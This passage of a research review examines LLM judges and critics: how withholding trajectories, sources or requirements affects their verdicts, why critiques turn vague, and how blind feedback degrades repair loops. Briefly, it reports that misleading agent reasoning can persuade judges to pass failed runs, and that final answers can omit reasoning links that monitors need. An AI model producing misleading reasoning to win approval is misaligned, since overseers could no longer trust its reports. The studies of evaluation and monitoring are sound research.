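The blocks that Sheshanarayana and Goli removed contain the agent's messages as well as its tool calls and their results, so their study can't isolate the effect of the reasoning text. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tests that effect with judges that assess agents carrying out tasks on websites. When the judges saw every action and observation but not the agent's reasoning, many recognized fewer of the successful runs, with a drop of up to 13 percentage points for OpenAI's o4-mini. The paper suggests that judges find bare actions hard to interpret. A critic that can't see the reasoning would therefore tend to object to good work. However, the paper's main finding is that misleading reasoning text could also persuade judges to pass failed runs.

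Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, ran a similar comparison on questions that models answered from memory, so there was no execution record to hide. Ten judges assessed the same answers with and without the reasoning that led to them. In one set, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, answered factual questions and got 23.2% of them right. On this set, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the right verdict 63.4% of the time without the reasoning and 76.2% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 75.8% to 84.0%. But when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers, its accuracy fell from 58.2% to 33.2%, mainly because the reasoning led it to accept more wrong answers.

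The stronger judges did not always benefit either. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions like the one about the bridge, DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 78.6% to 76.8% with the reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 84.6% to 78.4%. Tu and colleagues did not let the judges reason before giving a verdict, which may have limited how well the judges could use a long argument.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer loss in monitor performance for models that pass text through the same layers several times. Monitors that read only a model's final answer did much worse than monitors that read its reasoning. In several examples, the reasoning linked the answer to a cue in the prompt, but the final answer left out that link. The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often such omissions occur.

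Across these tests, reasoning text was a less dependable aid to the judge than the execution record. It can explain actions that would otherwise look odd, but how much it helps depends on the judge and the task.

### Withholding source material and requirements

Kumar and colleagues gave the same model the same instructions twice, once with the material that the output had to respect and once without it. For most datasets, they hid source material: retrieved passages for RAGTruth (answers to questions, summaries and descriptions of data), the article for FRANK (news summaries), the original sentence for translations, and supporting documents for collections of questions and claims. For IFEval, whose prompts set requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, they hid the instruction itself.

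The main comparison used three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17. They assessed 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it doesn't flag, so 0.5 is chance. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, so even the most capable judge did much worse without the document than the worst judge did with it.

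Results on RAGTruth followed the same ordering. Its scoring protocol compares the text that a judge quotes with the text that human annotators marked as wrong. The score, F1, combines the share of errors found with the share of quoted text that was wrong. Opus 4.8 scored 0.217 without the retrieved passages and 0.476 with them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest of the three, scored 0.336 with the passages. The researchers also tried to improve a judge that could not see the passages by adding a program that looked for contradictions within the answer. This cut false complaints from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer, but the share of real errors found fell from 65% to 30%. Most of the errors contradicted the source rather than other parts of the answer.

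The judges in this study erred in the opposite direction from the direct judges of agent runs, by flagging too much. On FRANK, Gemini without the article flagged 93% of the faulty sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences and slightly fewer of the faulty ones, so the article helped by reducing false flags. One likely reason for the difference between the studies is that Kumar and colleagues told their judges what kinds of errors to look for, while Sheshanarayana and Goli asked theirs for a verdict on a whole run. A judge that can't check its answer may give whichever one its instructions make easiest. When generators acted on false flags in Kumar and colleagues' repair loops, the output often ended up worse than before.

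Hiding the instruction also made the judge miss more errors on IFEval. It found 77.9% of the violated constraints when it could see the instruction and 37.5% when it couldn't, even though in the second case it had a list of the possible constraint types.

Giving the judge the source didn't always help much. Supporting knowledge raised balanced accuracy from 0.614 to 0.639 for dialogue, and the source document raised it from 0.689 to 0.700 for summaries of long documents. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the judge couldn't use a source that long.

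Before running the experiments, the researchers wrote down 83 testable clauses with numerical thresholds. Of the 81 they tested, only 32 met their threshold, although 50 went in the predicted direction. The records were in a private repository, so outsiders cannot verify when the team wrote them. The contrast between judges with and without the source held up well, but the exact effect sizes below come from single datasets and mostly from one judge.

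### Which material helps

A judge needs the source document that belongs to the answer it is checking. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge the source of a different RAGTruth item, matched for task and length, its false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The share of real errors it found also rose, from 61% to 76%, because it flagged more text and caught more errors by accident. With the true source, it found 92% of errors and made 7.5 false complaints per error-free answer. Mixing ten irrelevant documents with the true source did much less harm than replacing it, lowering the share of errors found to 87%.

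A reference answer can mislead a judge more than an irrelevant document can, because it looks like the evidence the judge needs. FRANK comes with a human-written summary of each article. With only this reference, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.552, no better than the 0.565 it achieved with neither text. Adding the reference to the article lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618 and removed 82% of the article's gain in precision (the share of complaints that are justified). A good summary can include facts that the reference leaves out, and the judge seems to have treated these as unsupported.

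The reference answer helped on questions with a single right answer, where the judge reached 0.919 with it, 0.852 with the supporting knowledge and 0.645 with neither. Part of this advantage is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats the reference. A developer who has a model answer should therefore check whether other answers could be equally good before showing it to the evaluator.

The judge needed little of the source to find most errors. For 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues picked the three source sentences closest to each claim, which came to 11% of the text. With only these, the judge kept 98% of its recall, the share of real errors it finds (0.908, compared with 0.927 for the whole source). However, recall was also fairly high, at 0.870, when the judge saw everything except those sentences. Removing them had a larger effect on false complaints, which nearly tripled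 from the 3.36 per error-free answer seen with the whole source. With only the selected sentences, false complaints rose slightly to 3.73, which was enough to miss the threshold the researchers had set.

Two small changes to the instructions also reduced false complaints. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint lowered the rate from 3.36 to 2.88, though recall fell by half a percentage point. The other change was to state exactly what counts as an error. In an analysis that varied the inputs separately, the source accounted for the judge's whole gain in recall, while the stated requirements removed the most false complaints, 3.59 per error-free answer. Showing the judge the question improved neither measure. The researchers arrived at this division after their planned version of the analysis had failed, so it needs a fresh test. If it holds, critics will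 overlook errors when they lack the source and complain about things nobody asked for when they lack the requirements.

### Evidence about the wording of complaints

Neither of the two main studies scores the wording of critiques. Their closest measure of "insufficient evidence" is abstention, which records only that the judge gave no verdict, even if the judge also named the exact event it needed to see.

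Kumar and colleagues used two methods to match complaints about RAGTruth answers to 562 marked errors, and the methods disagreed about the blind judge. The strict method checked whether the text quoted in a complaint overlapped with an error. By this measure, the blind judge found 95% of the errors and the informed judge found 92%. The more generous method used a small language model to check whether the complaint identified the error. By that measure, the blind judge found 65% and the informed judge found 91%.

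The blind judge quoted so much of each answer that the quotes nearly always included the faulty passage, but its complaint often did not identify the error. One would expect a critic to write this way if it suspected a fault without knowing where it was. The evidence is weak, though. No person checked the matches, and the two methods disagree about whether the source helps at all, so the researchers do not base their main claim on either.

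Mohammadi's support-desk runs come closer to a direct test. In all 151 pairs compared where a fault left the reply unchanged, the judge that saw only the reply wrote the same rationale for the faulty run and the matching run without the fault. The model ran without random sampling, so identical inputs had to produce identical text, but the result shows that a generator would in practice receive an explanation unrelated to its mistake.

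The judges also had to choose the type of fault from a list of six. On this task the step-checking judge scored 0.606 (an F1 score averaged over the types) and the reply-only judge 0.300. These scores depend on noticing a fault as well as naming it, and the judges' instructions differed. The step-checking judge was much better at locating faults than at naming them. Among the five types in which the fault lies in a step the agent took, it detected 209 faults and identified the right step for all of them. Across all six types, it misnamed 29% of the faults it detected.

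## Causes of vague criticism other than missing information

Mohammadi's step-checking judge read every step but still misnamed many of the faults it detected. Hidden steps can't explain those mistakes, and they may not explain all vague critiques either. No study has measured how much vagueness would remain if a critic saw everything, but there is evidence that critics can lack the ability to find a fault, fail to use evidence in their context, misjudge steps they have read, or receive prompts that don't request detail.

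### Similar verdicts, different reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons 19 models gave for preferring one response to another with expert annotators' reasons for their own preferences on the same pairs. The researchers used GPT-5 to break each expert explanation into separate points. Each judge model read the user's request and both responses in full, then listed five reasons, which another model matched one to one with the experts' points. A reason that raised a problem without locating it scored zero. A judge's rationale consistency is the average share of the experts' points that it recovers.

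OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o3-mini chose the experts' preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one example, a user wanted ads for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts objected that the worse response never named the product and exceeded the limit, and o3 made both points. o3-mini picked the same winner but praised the emoji and clear labels. It also gave that response credit for its "Under 100 Characters" heading without checking the length.

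Missing information can't explain this difference, because both models had the same text. However, rationale consistency measures agreement with experts as well as specificity, so a precise complaint that no expert raised also scores zero. This may partly explain why even the best models reached only about 0.4.

Reviews of scientific papers show a similar difference between models. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Qwen3 and Llama 4 review 50 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They scored these reviews and human ones with GranuScore, an automatic measure on which lower values mean finer detail. GPT-5 averaged 60.7, compared with 68.4 for human reviewers and about 70 for the other two models. GPT-5 also referred to figures, tables, sections and equations much more often than human reviewers, while Llama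 4 rarely pointed to a specific place.

### Evidence in the context that the critic does not use

A critic can have the relevant passage in its context and still make little use of it. *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) had each of two models answer questions that depended on a supplied passage, then judge its own answers with the same passage available. The models were more accurate at answering than at judging on every question set except MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions and one of the four tested.

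The models would have given more correct verdicts on those three sets by approving every answer. If 80% of the answers are correct, for example, a judge that approves everything is right 80% of the time.

Bandyopadhyay also measured attention, the weights that determine how strongly each part of the context feeds into the model's next computation. The models attended to the passage three to five times less when evaluating than when generating, and attended very little to the candidate answer. A critic that works this way would have little basis for specific criticism. But attention weights are an imperfect guide to what influences an output, and the experiment tested verdicts, not written critiques. Judges also make some use of sources, since Kumar and colleagues' judges improved a great deal when they received them. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports a similar accuracy result across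 multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems, where models were often worse at verifying solutions than at solving the same tasks.

Agent trajectories pose a harder problem, because a critic must pick one step out of many. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models complete transcripts of failed runs and asked for the earliest step that caused the failure. Five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic named the labelled step in 43–52% of runs averaging 9 steps and 25–39% of runs averaging 29 steps, although the percentages suggest that the set of longer runs had only 28. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) also found that long runs reduce models' accuracy more at locating the first error than at judging individual steps, and that models overlook small errors in long texts.

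Zheng and colleagues then tested seven small open-weight models with a probe, a simple classifier trained to identify the failing step from a model's internal activations. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the probe found the step in 47.6% of the short runs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. The researchers call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. The comparison favours the probe, though, because it was trained on transcripts with the failing step labelled, and the prompted model was not. A second experiment is better evidence that the models fail to use information they have. The researchers identified attention heads (small components of the model) that tended to focus on the failing step, and fed the step those heads focused on into the heads that shape the answer. This raised the same model's accuracy to 30.2%, without giving it the correct step for any run it was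 tested on.

### Wrong judgments of visible steps

In *Dual-Track CoT*, Patil, Ramesh and Chatterjee (2026) built a refinement loop that hides almost nothing from the evaluator. One small Llama model solves a school mathematics problem one step at a time. A second copy of the model, the evaluator, reads the problem, the accepted steps and the proposed next step. It gives the proposed step a score from 0 to 3 and a one-sentence hint. The solver must retry any step that scores 0 or 1, up to a fixed number of attempts.

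Sometimes this works well. When the solver miscalculated the distance between two stops on a journey, the evaluator gave the step 0 and supplied the right subtraction, which the solver then used. But the researchers read all 50 solutions and found many failures:

- In problem 45, the first step was correct, but the evaluator gave it a low score and a vague hint.
- In problem 8, about a file download, it rejected a reasonable first step and offered an irrelevant hint about "load".
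- In problem 2, the solver read 150% as 0.15, and the evaluator accepted the step.
- In problem 22, the solver invented calendar years for a question that gave only ages. The evaluator accepted these too, since the arithmetic was consistent.
- In problem 24, the solver repeated one sentence over several steps and kept receiving high scores.
- In problem 44, the evaluator noticed that a step was bad but criticized the wrong part of it.

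Only the first of these is clearly vague. In the others, the evaluator approved a bad step or was specific about the wrong thing. Patil and colleagues trained the evaluator on ratings of steps, with no examples of good hints, which they suggest limited how targeted its feedback could be. The complete system solved 72% of the problems, compared with 78% for the original model alone, but with 50 problems this difference could be due to chance. Results from an evaluator this small are also weak evidence of what current large models would do.

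Much stronger judges can be specific and wrong as well. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, studied failed attempts by a coding agent to fix software bugs. They restarted the agent from many points in each run and counted how often it went on to succeed. If *V*(*h*<sub>t</sub>) is the probability of success from the history after step *t*, the damage done at that step is

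Δ<sub>t</sub> = *V*(*h*<sub>t−1</sub>) − *V*(*h*<sub>t</sub>)

and the decisive step is the one with the largest drop. Four OpenAI models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, read 47 failed runs in full and named the first mistake in each. Only 7 of their 188 answers matched the decisive step. For about two-thirds of the steps they named, the agent's chance of success had not fallen at all. The two GPT-6 judges also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, though a successful run can include a mistake that the agent later repairs.

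Finding the decisive step in a failed run may be close to impossible from the transcript alone. A human annotator with a software background labelled 30 of the failed runs and found the decisive step in two. Some failures built up over several steps, with no single step responsible for most of the loss, and the estimates of the decisive step were uncertain in many runs. A transcript records what the agent did but not how often it would have recovered, so a critic that sees the whole trajectory can still lack information about the cause.

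### What developers ask for and reward

Shen and colleagues' prompt called for a step number or a statement that there was no mistake, so a judge that found a mistake had to be specific, however confident it was. Other requests allow more general replies. *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows two critiques of one solution to a competition mathematics problem. The outcome-level critique says that the answer is wrong and suggests rechecking the cases or counting differently. The step-level critique approves steps 1–4 and explains that step 5 counts *k* = 0 twice. This is a single chosen example, but it shows how much the requested level of critique can matter.

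The best-known figures on generic comments come from *MARG* (D'Arcy, Hope and colleagues, 2024), an early system for reviewing scientific papers. Nine researchers rated comments on papers they had uploaded. They rated 60% of the comments from an earlier GPT-4 method as generic, but that method cut long papers short. A second baseline split the whole paper into chunks and asked for review comments in a one-line prompt. They rated more than half of its comments as generic too.

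MARG used the same model and the same text, but only 29% of its comments were generic. It assigned separate groups of agents to experiments, clarity and impact, then had another group make each comment clear, specific and valid. Better instructions probably explain some of the improvement, but MARG's agents could also exchange information between chunks, and the system processed about 1.2 million tokens per paper, compared with 15,500 for the one-line request. With nine raters, the increase over the earlier GPT-4 method in the overall share of specific comments was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08), but the increase in "very specific" comments was (*p* = 0.002).

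A broad rubric can lead to vague criticism, just as a one-line request can, because a general remark adequately answers a general criterion such as clarity. Criteria written for the particular output may avoid this. A single score is even less specific, since 1 out of 3 can mean an arithmetic slip or a misread question. Patil and colleagues planned to score validity, relevance and other qualities separately, but dropped the plan because their evaluator could not produce stable scores for them.

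Training can also reward a judge for its verdict alone. A judge choosing between two responses will often be right by chance, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that training then reinforces whatever critique came with the correct choice. Wang and colleagues found that most of their model's reasons cited concrete evidence before training on verdicts alone, which moved the model towards statements such as "the code has a logical error". The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, as labelled by another model, and rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21.

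The researchers then multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for how well the judge's reasons matched the experts'. Rationale consistency rose to 0.37, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. The judge saw the same requests and responses under both rewards, so this is strong evidence that training can make reasons vague without any loss of information. On creative writing, which was outside the training data, consistency rose only from 0.24 to 0.25.

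### Measuring specificity

The most direct measure is the share of generic comments. D'Arcy and colleagues asked raters whether each comment was specific to the paper or could apply to many papers. The organizers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, used a similar test in 2026. Their rating scale for reviews, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), puts "a generic review applicable to any paper" in its lowest grade. Detail can mislead raters, though. One MARG comment lists six methods that a paper had used for comparison, but its request for comparisons with "other state-of-the-art methods" would suit almost any paper.

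*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test that needs no such rating. The test swaps LLM reviews between papers and measures how much they still overlap with the human reviews. If all the comments were generic, the swap would not change the overlap. The thesis concludes that the model could write non-generic feedback, but the test does not show what share of the comments were generic, because a few specific ones would be enough to lower the overlap.

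Rubric scores divide specificity into parts. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) uses a scale that distinguishes whether authors can tell which part of a paper a comment addresses from whether the comment details what is wrong there. *RbtAct* (2026) scores how actionable a comment is, from "improve experiments" at the bottom to a short plan with locations and tests at the top. *ProReviewer* (2026) also scores technical depth and whether the comment justifies its criticism. A single overall score is less informative. Fichtl and colleagues' LLM judge gave Qwen3's reviews 5.8 out of 7 and Llama 4's 3.5, although their GranuScores were nearly identical.

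For agent runs, researchers can check whether a critic names the labelled step, but what this check measures depends on what the label means. *AgentAtlas* (2026) suggests that some near misses occur because a model names the observation that exposed an error while the label marks the decision that caused it. Shen and colleagues' results suggest a larger problem, which is that a critic could agree with a human label and still miss the step that caused the failure.

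Matching critiques against human ones tests their content as well as their location. D'Arcy and colleagues counted a match only if the generated comment was at least as specific as the human one. When they relaxed this rule, the earlier GPT-4 method recovered many more human comments, because many of its matches were vague. Review length also affects how many human concerns are matched. GPT-5's reviews contained a median of 36 separate concerns, compared with 11 for human reviewers, and its advantage in covering human concerns mostly disappeared after Fichtl and colleagues adjusted for this.

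Li and colleagues' measure also penalizes errors. It checks a critique against a list of key points and counts those it matches (*m*), leaves out (*u*) or misstates (*e*):

score = 2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*)

Suppose the key points for the bridge question are that the agent opened the wrong biography and that the right one was also in the search results. A critique that includes only the first point scores 2/3. If it also misstates the second, it scores 1/2, so a false detail lowers the score more than an omission does. A critique that says only "insufficient evidence" scores zero.

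Specificity and correctness need separate scores because a comment can have one without the other. In *PeerCheck* (2026), annotators most often chose revised LLM reviews as the most specific, but human reviews as the most faithful to the paper. Correctness mattered more to D'Arcy and colleagues' raters, who rated 97% of comments with a major inaccuracy as bad. Among accurate comments, they rated 57% of the specific ones and 19% of the generic ones as good.

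### An experiment to separate the causes

A direct test would give one critic the same faulty outputs, requirements, source material and instructions, both with and without the trajectory. Mohammadi's simulated support runs would be a convenient starting point, because each has a known fault and a matching clean run. The critic would write several critiques of each output in each condition, since its answers may vary. In Shen and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 named the same step in all three attempts for only 6 of 20 runs.

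People would then code the critiques in random order without knowing the condition. One group would judge specificity from the critique and the output, and another would judge correctness against a record of the actual fault. Complete blinding is difficult because a critique that quotes a search result reveals that the critic saw the trajectory. The coders could replace such quotations with neutral descriptions before rating specificity, as long as they kept the originals for checking correctness. The test should also include clean runs, as Shen and colleagues' study did, to catch critics that find faults everywhere.

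Suppose that 70% of critiques are generic when the trajectory is hidden from the critic and 45% are generic when it is shown. Showing the trajectory would then reduce generic critiques by 25 percentage points, and the remaining 45% would need another explanation. The reduction would be an improvement only if the share of critiques that are both specific and correct also rose, since the critic might otherwise have replaced vague complaints with false ones.

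Two additions would help explain the remaining 45 points. One is to ask the critic explicitly where the fault is and what is wrong. The other is to give it a short excerpt containing the faulty step and whatever is needed to recognize it, so that it doesn't have to search a long log.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Generic with the trajectory hidden, specific and correct with it shown | Missing information |
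| Generic with the trajectory shown, but specific and correct after the more explicit request | The request |
| Generic or wrong with the full trajectory, but correct with the excerpt | Failure to use what is in the context |
| Generic or wrong even with the excerpt and the explicit request | Misjudgment or lack of ability |

These causes can combine. A trajectory may help only when the request asks the critic to use it, so the experiment should test both requests with the trajectory hidden and shown. Mohammadi's comparison of views and instructions had this design, but it scored whether the judge flagged a fault, not how specific its explanation was. Another control would be to show the critic the trajectory of a different run of similar length. If critiques became more detailed but no more accurate, the extra text would have given the critic more to mention without helping it find the fault.

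## What uninformed feedback does to revision

Unhelpful feedback gives the generator either no direction, as "insufficient evidence" does, or the wrong one. If a critic tells the bridge agent that it misread the date of death, the agent will reread the page about the mining engineer and find 1949 again. It may then keep its answer or change something else. The vague feedback at least leaves it free to look for the real mistake. In experiments, most of the harm from wrong directions comes from generators changing work that was already correct.

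### Specific, generic and no feedback

In an early comparison, Madaan and colleagues (2023) tested SELF-REFINE under three feedback conditions. In the first, they prompted the model to write feedback that named the phrases to change and proposed a concrete change, such as "Avoid repeated calculations in the for loop". In the second, the model wrote generic feedback, such as "Improve the efficiency of the code". In the third, it revised without feedback.

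| Task | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making programs faster | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

The first row gives the percentage of programs the model sped up, and the other two give preference scores. Specific feedback did best on every task, but on two of them it beat generic feedback by only 1.5 and 2.4 points. A generator that has the whole program in its input may need little more than a reminder that speed matters.

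The critic had the same information in all of these conditions, and its feedback was generic because of the prompt. The table therefore shows how much generic feedback harms a generator's revisions, but not why critics give it. The results also come from models of the GPT-3.5 generation.

On school mathematics problems, the same loop gained at most 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, so the generator usually had nothing to act on. The gain rose to more than 5 points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong.

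Part of SELF-REFINE's success came from the critic passing on a requirement that the generator lacked, as the grader did with the brief on fast charging. One task called for text that used 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt did not clearly require all of them, but the feedback prompt included an instruction to look for missing ones. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* and found that feedback raised coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. They then added a sentence to the original prompt explicitly asking for all of the concepts. The first draft now covered 81.8%, and revising it with feedback lowered that to 75.1%. Giving the generator the requirement at the start also takes less computation than adding it through feedback.

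### Finding a mistake and fixing it

Huang and colleagues mainly studied reasoning problems, asking a model to review its own answer without outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. When the researchers used the answer key to stop revision once an answer was correct, accuracy on the same tests rose to 97.5% for GPT-4 and 89.7% for GPT-3.5.

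Simple arithmetic explains much of this contrast. Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct before revision, *f* the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and *b* the share of correct answers that it breaks. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*

At 95.5% accuracy there are 21 correct answers for every wrong one, so the model must fix wrong answers at 21 times the rate at which it breaks correct ones to keep its accuracy from falling. With an answer key, *b* is zero because the loop never revises a correct answer. The gains with the key therefore don't show that a model can improve its work when nobody tells it which answers are wrong.

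Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested error finding and correction separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by Google's PaLM 2 and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. The best of five models, GPT-4, found the right location (or correctly reported no mistake) in only 52.87% of cases. The researchers then told PaLM 2 where the mistake was, but not what was wrong. The model discarded the faulty step and everything after it, sampled up to eight replacements to get a different step, and continued from there.

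Across five tasks, revising with the true location of the faulty step fixed 18–44% of the wrong answers, compared with 5–22% when the location was random. It also made 0–11% of the correct answers wrong, compared with 7–16% for random locations, although most tasks had only 45 solutions with correct answers. Some correct answers were lost even with true locations because a solution can reach the right answer despite a faulty step.

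The largest gain was on a task that involves tracking objects as people swap them, where *f* was 0.44 and *b* was 0.07. Tyen and colleagues note that the procedure would raise a generator with 50% accuracy to 68.6% but lower one with 99% accuracy to 92.8%. According to the formula, the procedure stops helping when the generator's accuracy reaches about 87%. Accurate feedback can therefore make a strong generator worse if the loop also revises correct answers.

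Models that write out long reasoning before they answer have since become much better at finding mistakes in such solutions. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) used the same five tasks and found that OpenAI's o3 located the first mistake in 64–92% of solutions, depending on the task, compared with 17–62% for GPT-4. They also planted wrong steps in the correct reasoning of nine open-weight models, and the models usually still reached the right answer. Because that test used only problems that every model could solve, it shows that models can recover from a planted error but not whether they can recover from their own misunderstanding.

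These puzzles also give the critic all the information it needs. The improvement doesn't carry over to long agent runs. Shen and colleagues' judges read complete transcripts of such runs and rarely identified the decisive step.

Outside feedback still helps newer models, but it helps the larger ones less. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model fixed 70% of the problems in naturally occurring responses without feedback and 89% with it, while a small model fixed 26% without it and 53% with it. A strong generator that rereads its own work may find most of the faults a critic would report, so a test of a critic needs to compare it with a second attempt made without feedback.

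### Repair loops with a blind judge

Kumar and colleagues made that comparison while varying what the judge could see. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B wrote responses to IFEval prompts, and a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reported faults. Each model then revised its own responses, and a program rechecked every constraint, so no LLM graded revisions that another LLM had requested. The blind judge saw only the response, not the instruction or a list of possible constraint types. The generator could see the instruction throughout.

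The test covered 1,080 responses with 1,664 constraints, of which 84% passed at the start. One round of feedback changed the pass rate as follows:

- complaints from the blind judge: −0.145
- a bare instruction to revise: +0.025
- complaints from an informed judge: +0.038
- an exact list of failed constraints from the checking program: +0.059

When given the blind judge's reports, the generators fixed 90 constraints and broke 331. With the bare instruction, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The reports therefore made almost no difference to the number of repairs, but the generators broke about six times as many constraints. They fixed about a third of the failed constraints and broke about a quarter of the satisfied ones. Because satisfied constraints outnumbered failed ones by five to one, this resulted in a net loss.

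Of the 331 constraints the generators broke, the judge had wrongly flagged 185 as failing. It had not flagged the other 146, which the generators broke while editing something else. Correct feedback can also lead to such side effects. The generators broke 13 constraints when they acted on the exact list, which contained only real failures.

The informed judge's advantage over the bare instruction was only 0.013, and on a subset of 300 responses the bare instruction did slightly better (+0.059 against +0.048). Kumar and colleagues therefore do not claim that one round of informed feedback beats simply asking for a revision. The difference between blind and informed feedback is much larger and better supported.

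The harm from the blind judge's feedback also grows with repetition. Over three rounds on the same 300 responses, with new judgments each round, its feedback lowered the pass rate from 0.851 to 0.731, then 0.706 and finally 0.683. The informed judge's feedback raised the pass rate to about 0.926, compared with 0.899 for repeated instructions to revise and 0.931 for the exact list. But the informed judge pooled complaints from three samples. With only one sample per round, the pass rate ended at 0.874, lower than with repeated instructions to revise.

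Acting on fewer complaints reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. In a separate run, the pass rate fell by 0.101 when the generators acted on all of the blind judge's complaints and by 0.038 when they acted only on the most severe one.

Most deployed judges see at least the user's request, so a judge that can't see the task at all is an extreme case. The researchers therefore tested a milder version where the judge saw the request without any requirements on format, length or wording, as if a developer had put those in separate instructions. The pass rate still fell by 0.080, with 66 constraints broken and 28 fixed, and two repeat runs gave almost the same result. When the judge saw a random 63% of the constraints, the pass rate rose by 0.042, close to the 0.048 gain from seeing all of them. A partial list may help by showing the judge what kinds of faults matter.

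### Question answering and arithmetic

The same experiment gave less uniform results on two other kinds of task. Llama 3.1 8B answered factual questions from HaluEval and arithmetic problems from GSM8K, then revised its answers. For the factual questions, the blind judge lacked only the supporting knowledge. For arithmetic, it saw the worked solution but not the problem. Kumar and colleagues also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge in place of Gemini. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy after one round.

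| Feedback | Question answering | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Blind judge, Gemini | −3.7 | −3.7 |
| Blind judge, Haiku | −7.3 | −3.7 |
| Informed judge, Gemini | +1.3 | −2.0 |
| Informed judge, Haiku | +15.7 | +5.7 |
| Bare instruction to revise | −3.0 | −19.3 |
| Verdict from the answer key | about +4 | +3.0 |

Blind feedback lowered accuracy in every case, though for arithmetic the uncertainty range reaches zero with both judges. On instruction following, Haiku's blind feedback lowered the pass rate by 0.092, while its informed feedback raised it by 0.071. Two more runs with Haiku gave effects in the same direction on all three tasks. The benefit of information depended much more on the judge than the harm from blind feedback did. Gemini's criticisms of arithmetic solutions were usually wrong even when it was given the problem, and acting on them fixed 23 solutions and broke 29.

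The bare instruction, which had helped with instruction following, was the worst treatment for arithmetic, where it led the generator to change 69 of 265 correct solutions to incorrect ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a generator can check a constraint by rereading the instruction but has nothing new to consult after finishing a calculation, so a request to revise encourages needless changes. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, a critic that writes "insufficient evidence" about a correct answer may do similar damage, because that reply gives the generator little more than a request to revise.

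The answer key's verdict was always correct, but it showed only that an answer was wrong, not how to fix it. The informed Haiku judge made some false complaints but still produced larger gains on both tasks, presumably because it could identify the fault. Direction helped more than perfect accuracy for this judge, but not for the other one.

None of these judges was missing only the trajectory. Kumar and colleagues withheld requirements or source material, and in the arithmetic test the blind judge could read the generator's written working. A critic that knows the requirements and sources but not the trajectory may well do less harm, since it could still supply the right answer in a case like the bridge question. But it might also approve bad runs, as Sheshanarayana and Goli's direct judges often did once part of the log was hidden, and in a loop that would leave the output unrevised.

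### Scores, labels and free text

The developer chooses the form of a critic's reports, and the generator receives the critic's information only in that form. Kumar and colleagues tested several forms on the subset of 300 IFEval responses. An informed judge produced every form except the exact list, which again came from the checking program.

| Report to the generator | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|
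| Score from 1 to 5 | +0.036 |
| Labels for the constraints that failed | +0.013 |
| Complaints in free text | +0.059 |
| Exact list of failures | +0.074 |
| No report, only an instruction to revise | +0.059 |

Small differences in this table mean little, since two runs of the informed judge on these responses gave gains of 0.048 and 0.059. Providing the score did worse than providing no report. The score doesn't identify any constraint, and the judge gave 192 of 298 responses the top mark.

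The result for labels is more surprising, because labels seem more precise than free text. A label such as "word limit" names the exact fault, but the judge attached labels to 60.5% of the constraints that the response had satisfied. The figure for free text was 51.9%, although that estimate relies on an automatic keyword match. Free text may also give the generator more to check against the instruction, so it can disregard a bad complaint.

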